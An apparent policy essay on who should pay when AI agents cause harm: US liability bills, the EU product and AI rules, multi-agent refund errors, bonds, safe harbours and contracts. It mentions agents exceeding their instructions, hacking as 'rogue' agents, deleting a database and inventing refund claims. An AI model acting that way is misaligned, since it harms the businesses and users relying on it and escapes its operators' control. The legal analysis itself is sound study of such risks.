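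| Hawley-Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for operators and developers when agents hack | Introduced by 1 October |

Neither lawsuit seeks damages for Hugging Face. OpenAI both built the models and ran the agents, so neither court will have to decide how to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate operator. Even if both lawsuits succeed, the victim of an accident like the one at PocketOS might still not know whom to sue.

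The Hawley-Murphy bill covers both developers and operators. Its hardest problem is criminal liability. If prosecutors still had to prove that somebody intended the break-in, they would face the same difficulty as under the CFAA. Dropping that requirement would be unusual for a serious crime, but American law sometimes punishes managers for dangers they failed to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat infestation in one of its food warehouses. He was fined $250, and most people would find a long prison sentence harder to justify without proof of intent.

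Hawley describes his aim as "if you break it, you pay for it." He also wants product liability standards for AI developers, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that this puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party. The administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

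Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That could matter to a victim like the lamp shop, which has no contract with the developer. On 2 December, House Democrats signalled that they would push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

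### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive classifies software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or is supplied over the internet. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985, so a victim's rights may depend on which version of a model caused the damage.

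The claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
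- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

A woman whose AI agent wiped her family photographs could claim under these rules, because they cover the destruction of personal data. The lamp shop couldn't claim if it is a company, because only individuals can. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses or property used only for business. It applies to manufacturers and certain suppliers, not to a business that merely uses an agent, but an operator becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control.

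Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December. If a country is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Courts would have to interpret the old national law consistently with the directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals with companies' duties before anything goes wrong. The Act puts most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on the provider. Under Article 25, another company takes over that role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

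If a recruitment firm uses a general-purpose office agent to reject job applicants, the firm becomes the provider and must meet the Act's requirements on testing, records and human oversight. Unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it must give the firm the necessary information and technical help. Companies that supply models, tools or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access they will give. Some free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement.

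This could prevent each company from having part of the information about an agent while nobody is responsible for the whole. But an agent that files refund claims isn't normally high-risk, so Article 25 wouldn't apply to it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the high-risk rules, in most cases to December 2027. Article 25 also gives victims no right to compensation, although a breach of the Act's safety requirements could help them prove a defect under the directive.

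### When several firms' agents interact

Suppose the honest refund firm's agent passes each customer's complaint to another company's agent, which writes a damage report. A third company's agent runs the lamp shop's refund desk. A customer says a lamp "may have a crack". The refund agent shortens this to "cracked", the report agent adds convincing details, and the third agent refunds the whole order. After a month of similar cases, the shop has lost $12,000.

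The shop may be sure that one of the companies was careless but unable to show which. Suppose the surviving evidence suggests a 40 per cent chance that the refund firm was at fault, 35 per cent for the report writer and 25 per cent for the refund desk. A civil court will hold a company liable only if it was more likely than not at fault. None of the three chances is above 50 per cent, so the shop loses against all three companies, even though one of them owes it money.

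American courts have occasionally shifted the burden of proof to avoid such a result. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove which of them had fired it, so California's highest court made each hunter liable unless that hunter could show that the pellet wasn't his. The shop can't easily rely on that case, because it would first have to prove that all the companies had been careless.

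*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) comes closer. A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court required the doctors and nurses to explain what had happened, because he had been unconscious while they treated him. The shop similarly can't see what passes between other companies' agents. But the medical staff had all been responsible for the patient's care, and the report writer may never have heard of the shop. Courts have also been cautious about extending the decision.

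Shifting the burden of proof would also give companies a reason to keep records, because a complete log would be the best defence for a company that had to prove its innocence. The refund firm would keep the customer's original words and the report writer would keep the message it received, and comparing the two would show where "may have" disappeared. But a small company with poor records could have to pay for a larger one's mistake, and companies might refuse to deal with agents they didn't know.

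The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have brought claims under it, but they would still usually have had to prove the fault itself. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Joint liability addresses a different problem, that a company at fault may be unable to pay. Suppose the shop proves its case and the court assigns 50 per cent of the blame to the refund firm, 30 per cent to the report writer and 20 per cent to the refund desk, but the refund firm is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the shop recovers $6,000. If they are jointly liable, the shop can collect the full $12,000 from the other two, which must then try to recover the extra from the bankrupt firm. California keeps joint liability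 for financial losses, but many other states have limited or abolished it. The EU's product directive makes companies jointly liable when they are responsible for the same damage.

Joint liability doesn't help a victim who can't prove anybody's fault, because a company has to be liable before it can be jointly liable. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help either if every company was careful. Each may have tested its own agent and found that it summarised, wrote or paid correctly, because the failure appeared only when the three worked together. The shop could argue that the companies should have tested the combination, but an agent that chooses its partners as it goes may work with agents that didn't exist when it was tested. The shop then bears the loss unless a law makes somebody pay regardless of fault.

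## How could responsibility be divided along the chain?

If lawmakers decide that somebody should pay for the harm, the usual answer in the economics of law is to hold liable the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, which LawAI calls the least-cost avoider. Liability gives that party a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents.

Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, put the idea in a form that courts can use. A judge decides which party was best placed to work out whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on the answer, and leaves the loss with that party. The judge doesn't have to weigh the precaution's costs and benefits.

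People often disagree about who is responsible for a harm. In LawAI's example, a model gives a false medical answer. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering it could have added a warning, a platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it. As a starting point, LawAI suggests holding developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures, and users for deliberate misuse.

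In the lamp case, the shop may have been able to prevent the loss at the lowest cost, by sending credit only to the email address on the original order. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, answer this kind of objection with the example of pedestrians, who can avoid accidents by staying at home. The law still holds careless drivers liable, but reduces the award if the pedestrian was careless too. A court could similarly award the shop only part of its $14,000.

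### When the cheapest preventer has no money

Suppose a reseller doesn't check who its customers are, and they cause $1,000,000 of harm to strangers every year. An identity check would cost $50,000 a year and prevent $400,000 of that harm, so it is worth making. Suppose also that nobody else could prevent as much harm for the same money, and that the law therefore makes the reseller pay for all the harm its customers cause.

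The reseller has only $20,000, because its owner regularly takes out the profits. It owes $1,000,000 if it skips the check and $600,000 if it spends $50,000 of its income on the check, but it loses the same $20,000 either way. Skipping the check therefore saves it $50,000, and a larger judgment would not change that.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it equaled its assets. A firm with $30,000 reacts to a possible $100,000 judgment as it would to one for $30,000. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. Some firms deliberately keep few assets. Lichtman and Posner mention taxi companies that put each cab in a separate corporation, and a reseller could do the same with each group of customers.

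The table shows how different rules would change the choice in this example.

| Rule | Who decides | Cost without the check | Cost with the check | Is the check worth making for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller liable for all harm | Reseller | $20,000 | $70,000 | No |
| The same, with the owner depositing a $100,000 bond | Reseller | $120,000 | $170,000 | No |
| Reseller liable only if it skips the check, with the same bond | Reseller | $120,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
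| Reseller must insure in full | Reseller | $1,000,000 | $650,000 | Yes |
| Model vendor pays whatever the reseller can't | Vendor | $980,000 | $630,000 | Yes |

A bond is money set aside for victims to claim. In the second row, it doesn't affect whether the reseller makes the check, because the harm remaining after the check would still use up the whole bond. Under that rule, the bond would have to exceed $630,000 before the check paid for itself. If the reseller is liable only when it skips the check, a bond of just over $30,000 is enough, because making the check frees it from liability. Shavell similarly argues that negligence gives poorer firms a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does.

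Smaller amounts of cover can work when the danger is a single rare accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, imagines a person with $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Reducing that chance by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $100 in expected liability. With $500,000 of insurance, it also takes $500 off the premium. An agent that might one day break into a hospital's computer systems poses a similar risk. Steady fraud is different because a precaution that only reduces the losses may still leave them far above the policy limit.

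Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see whether the insured firm is taking it. Otherwise the premium doesn't depend on care, and a fully insured reseller has no reason to spend $50,000 on it. An insurer could inspect a sample of the reseller's accounts, or charge more if the reseller had failed to answer trace requests. Requiring full cover would force the reseller to close if its customers wouldn't pay enough to meet a $600,000 premium. That may be the right result if the service does more harm than good, but Shavell warns that such requirements can also shut out firms that are worth having.

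Phone regulators are considering bonds for similar reasons. In March 2026 the FCC proposed that telemarketing providers post one before joining its database, and the National Consumer Law Center (2026) and seven other consumer groups supported the idea. They argue that holding a phone company liable is "largely meaningless" if it has no assets. A provider could get the bond from a surety, a company that promises to pay victims and then tries to recover the money from the provider. Premiums for similar state bonds are usually 1 to 10 per cent, so a $100,000 bond might cost $1,000 to $10,000 a year.

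The surety's checks may be as useful as the bond money, because the surety wants to know whom it can pursue. The consumer groups found a website that offers to register an American phone company for $2,000 and accepts cryptocurrency. An anonymous owner could buy that service but would struggle to get a bond. Honest newcomers would also find it harder to get one, since sureties charge more to firms with poor credit or no record. At the top rate, the premium would take half of the example reseller's $20,000.

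### Hard to find or unable to pay

Some resellers have money but are hard to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish this problem from a lack of money because the two affect behaviour differently. A poor firm pays for harm only up to the value of its assets, while a firm that usually escapes pays, on average, a fraction of the harm.

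Suppose a wealthy reseller expects victims to find it one time in ten. The $50,000 check would then save it a tenth of $400,000, or $40,000, in expected damages, so it would skip the check. If a traceback system doubled the chance of finding it, the saving would rise to $80,000 and the check would be worthwhile. Doubling the damages would have the same effect in this calculation, but LawAI notes that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. Neither change would affect a reseller with only $20,000 to lose. Traceback therefore needs to come with a bond, insurance or a solvent company that pays in the reseller's place.

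### Comparing five arrangements

The table compares five ways to divide responsibility. The safe harbour and the rule that passes liability down the chain, away from the operator, extend existing law to AI agents.

| Arrangement | Does the victim get paid? | Does the best-placed firm take care? | Does ignorance pay? | Small firms and open-weight models | If the reseller is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
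| Developer strictly liable | Usually, if the developer is solvent | Yes for flaws in the model, less so for misuse | No | Could end open-weight releases by developers within reach of the courts | Still works if the developer is within reach |
| Operator alone liable | Only if he is found and can pay | Yes if he is honest and solvent | Yes, for companies in the middle | Easiest on both | Fails if the reseller won't name him |
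| Safe harbour for companies that answer traces | Gets a name, perhaps no money | Yes for identity checks and logs | No for identity, partly for content | Adds fixed costs; misses agents run at home | Works only if vendors refuse resellers that don't join |
| Liability passes down the chain | Usually | Yes, if the next firm can vet its customer | No | Firms may drop small customers; hosts pay for self-hosted models | Passes to the vendor |
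| Contracts, indemnities and insurance | Only if a liable firm has money or cover | Yes among firms that can bargain | Depends on the terms | Large vendors can dictate terms | Works if it posts money in advance |

### Strict liability for the developer

A developer can correct a flaw once, in the model, whereas thousands of operators would each have to guard against it. If the developer were strictly liable, victims also wouldn't have to prove fault. But the developer would pay even for harm it couldn't prevent, and would raise its prices to cover it. Lichtman and Posner make this argument about a shop that has to pay for its delivery drivers' unavoidable accidents. Delivery becomes more expensive, so the shop makes fewer deliveries.

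*Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* proposes strict liability for highly capable agents, together with compulsory logs and capital requirements modelled on those for banks. The capital requirements would help ensure that the liable company could pay. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

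That argument is strongest for the honest refund firm whose agent invents claims, and weaker for the lamp fraudster, whose agent did exactly what he wanted. The developer could have trained the model to refuse openly fraudulent requests, but the fraudster could have disguised his request. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also questions whether agents are too unusual for existing liability law, and favours targeted changes over a new system.

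Open-weight models are the hardest case. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control how people use it and may earn nothing from most uses. Unlimited strict liability would give the developer a strong reason to stop publishing. Operators could still download models from countries where American judgments are hard to enforce, so people harmed through those models would be no better off.

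### Liability for the operator alone

The operator chooses the task, the tools and the spending limit, and gets most of the benefit. If he alone is liable, no company in the middle of the chain has to read his messages or ask for his passport for fear of a lawsuit. Small hosts and open-weight developers can then serve the public without insuring against everything their users might do.

Lichtman and Posner explain that such a rule is enough when the wrongdoer is easy to find, is able to pay, and can readily bargain with the other companies. A large bank that runs a customer service agent meets these conditions. If the agent platform could prevent $400,000 of harm for $50,000, the bank would gain by paying the platform to do it, so the law wouldn't need to make the platform liable as well.

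The lamp fraudster isn't easy to find and may not be able to pay, so he has no reason to buy safeguards. A legal duty to insure would help with careless operators, as it does with drivers, but the fraudster would ignore it.

Arbel and colleagues propose an A-corp that could own property and be sued. Its agents would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so a judgment that took those resources away could deter the agents directly, even if the human owner had no idea what they were doing. But an A-corp with $20,000 would be no easier to deter than the reseller with $20,000, so it would need a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

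### A safe harbour for companies that answer

Under this arrangement, a host, reseller or vendor would owe the victim nothing for a customer's acts if it had verified its direct customer, kept connection logs for a set period, and named the customer by a deadline, such as one working day after a valid trace request.

Several existing ideas would protect companies from liability if they take certain precautions. In 2007, the law professor Mark Lemley proposed protecting internet companies that keep records of their customers' identities and disclose them under subpoena (cited in Perry and Zarsky, *Who Should Be Liable for Online Anonymous Defamation?*, 2015). The FCC has asked whether to protect phone companies that use effective automated systems to check customers and prevent illegal calls (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice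 Providers*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) considers a similar approach for AI agents, with immunity for companies that take precautions in advance.

The main advantage is that a company knows beforehand what it has to do. It doesn't have to guess which of a million customers is dishonest, or read their text to find out. A company that chooses not to find out who its customers are loses the protection, whereas such ignorance is usually rewarded. A company could still benefit from not knowing what its customers are doing, so the conditions should also include investigating credible complaints and closing the accounts of proven offenders.

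How long companies must keep logs matters as much as how quickly they must answer tracing requests. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026) describes the FCC's April proposal, under which phone companies would keep customers' details for four years after those customers leave. Victims of agents would need connection logs too, because a verified name is useless if nobody can link it to the harmful act. Keeping records of accounts, times and addresses for a year would expose less about customers than keeping their conversations for a month.

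A safe harbour is valuable only to a company that would otherwise face liability. Existing immunities and recent Supreme Court decisions already leave an American host with little to fear from a lawsuit by the lamp shop, so Congress or a state legislature would have to create the liability before it could offer protection from it. Even then, the shop would get a name but might not recover any money. A foreign reseller would join only if vendors had to refuse resellers that didn't, and a relay would still pose as ordinary customers.

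### Passing the loss down the chain

Perry and Zarsky propose what they call residual indirect liability for anonymous libel. The author of the libel is liable, but if the victim can't reasonably reach the author, the website that published it becomes liable instead. They compare this with three existing approaches:

- American law lets victims unmask and sue the author but largely protects the website, so a well-hidden author escapes.
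- Israeli law can hold the website liable but gives victims no procedure for unmasking the author, so the website has to pay for costly monitoring.
- European law can allow claims against both, which may mean paying for monitoring and unmasking at once.

Their rule gives the website an easier way to avoid liability, because it can collect users' details in advance. England's Defamation Act 2013 works in a similar way. A website can lose its defence if the victim can't identify the author and the website doesn't respond properly to a complaint. It can respond by supplying the author's contact details or removing the post. For most harm by agents, only naming the customer would help, because a host can't remove, for example, a refund claim that the shop has already paid.

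In the reseller example, passing the unpaid loss to the model vendor gives the vendor a $400,000 incentive to make sure somebody does the $50,000 check. The vendor could refuse to supply the reseller without proof of the check, or do the check itself. The rule also works when the reseller is foreign, because the victim can sue a domestic vendor instead. The vendor also has a reason to look for relays, since it would have to pay for losses caused by customers hidden behind accounts it had wrongly accepted.

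Under Perry and Zarsky's version, a website escapes liability by naming the author, even if the author has no money. This gap matters more for agents than for libel. They consider it minor because anonymous libel usually does limited damage, but they accept that the rule may need extending where wrongdoers can't normally pay. Without that extension, a criminal group could hire a penniless front man with a genuine passport.

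Extending the rule to customers who can't pay would close that gap but make every host an insurer for its poorer customers. A host might then demand a deposit from students or turn them away. Companies in the middle may also be too cautious because they don't get all the benefits of their customers' honest work. Lichtman and Posner reply that restaurants also benefit their neighbours, yet nobody suggests relaxing the health code for that reason. They would subsidise honest internet users instead of weakening liability. That is sound in theory, but governments may be reluctant to subsidise the customers of model resellers.

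The lamp fraudster used both a host and a reseller, so the law would also have to decide which of them pays. The simplest rule would let the shop claim from whichever it found first, probably the host, and let the two companies divide the bill according to how well each had checked him. If he ran an open-weight model on a rented server, only the host would be left to claim from. If he ran it at home, the next company in the chain would be his internet provider. Lichtman and Posner wanted internet providers to bear some responsibility for computer viruses, but a home provider has no easy way to tell a refund agent from a person filling in forms.

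### Leaving it to contracts

Companies can also divide the risk themselves by contract. A vendor could require a reseller to check its customers, carry insurance and repay whatever the vendor had to pay because of those customers. The companies know their own costs better than a legislature does, and they can change a contract in weeks when the technology changes. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* reports that a group of lawyers and academics in Britain found in July 2026 that existing law, particularly contract and negligence, may cover many cases involving agents but needs adapting.

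Contracts work well for dividing responsibility when the victim is one of the parties. A car rental firm that buys its software from a company like PocketOS can negotiate who pays if an agent deletes the database. The lamp shop has no contract with the fraudster's host, reseller or vendor, and they have no reason to promise it anything. They would have liability to divide among themselves only if the law made at least one of them liable to the shop.

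An indemnity also covers only as much as the company that gives it can pay. If the reseller with $20,000 promises to repay the vendor $980,000, the vendor will recover $20,000 at most. A careful vendor would therefore ask for money in advance. The consumer groups want phone companies' deposits and letters of credit to come from financial institutions in the United States, so that foreign law can't obstruct a claim. A vendor could set the same condition for a reseller in another country and use the money to pay victims, even if the reseller disappeared.

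Insurers may not want to sell enough cover. In 2004 Lichtman and Posner noted that insurers refused to sell much insurance against computer viruses because one virus could hit many customers at once. A flaw in a popular model could likewise produce claims from thousands of operators on the same day. Insurers could limit that risk by capping their total payout for any one model, but victims would then have to share the capped amount.

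### Combining the arrangements

A law could combine the safe harbour with the rule that passes liability down the chain. A company would have to pay when victims can't find its customer or collect from that customer, unless it had met the safe harbour's conditions. The threat of liability would give companies a reason to take care, and those that did could serve poorer customers without insuring them. In the reseller example, the combination would need only the smaller of the two bonds, because the reseller's liability would end once it made the check.

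In the lamp case, a host that accepted an email address and a prepaid card would owe the shop up to $14,000. A host that verified the man's passport, kept its logs and named him the next day would owe nothing, and the shop would have to sue him. In the case of the honest refund firm, the operator is already known, so the combination would add little. Strict liability for the developer, or ordinary negligence claims against both companies, would fit that case better.

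Some victims would still go unpaid, including the shop if the man had spent the money. No-fault compensation, which Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the "net", would pay victims regardless of who was to blame. Shavell points to similar funds, some financed by car insurers, for people injured by drivers who can't pay. Vendors and hosts could finance one for victims of agents through a small levy. But a host would save nothing by checking its customers if everyone paid the same levy, and a shop that expected the fund to repay it would have less reason to fix its refund form.
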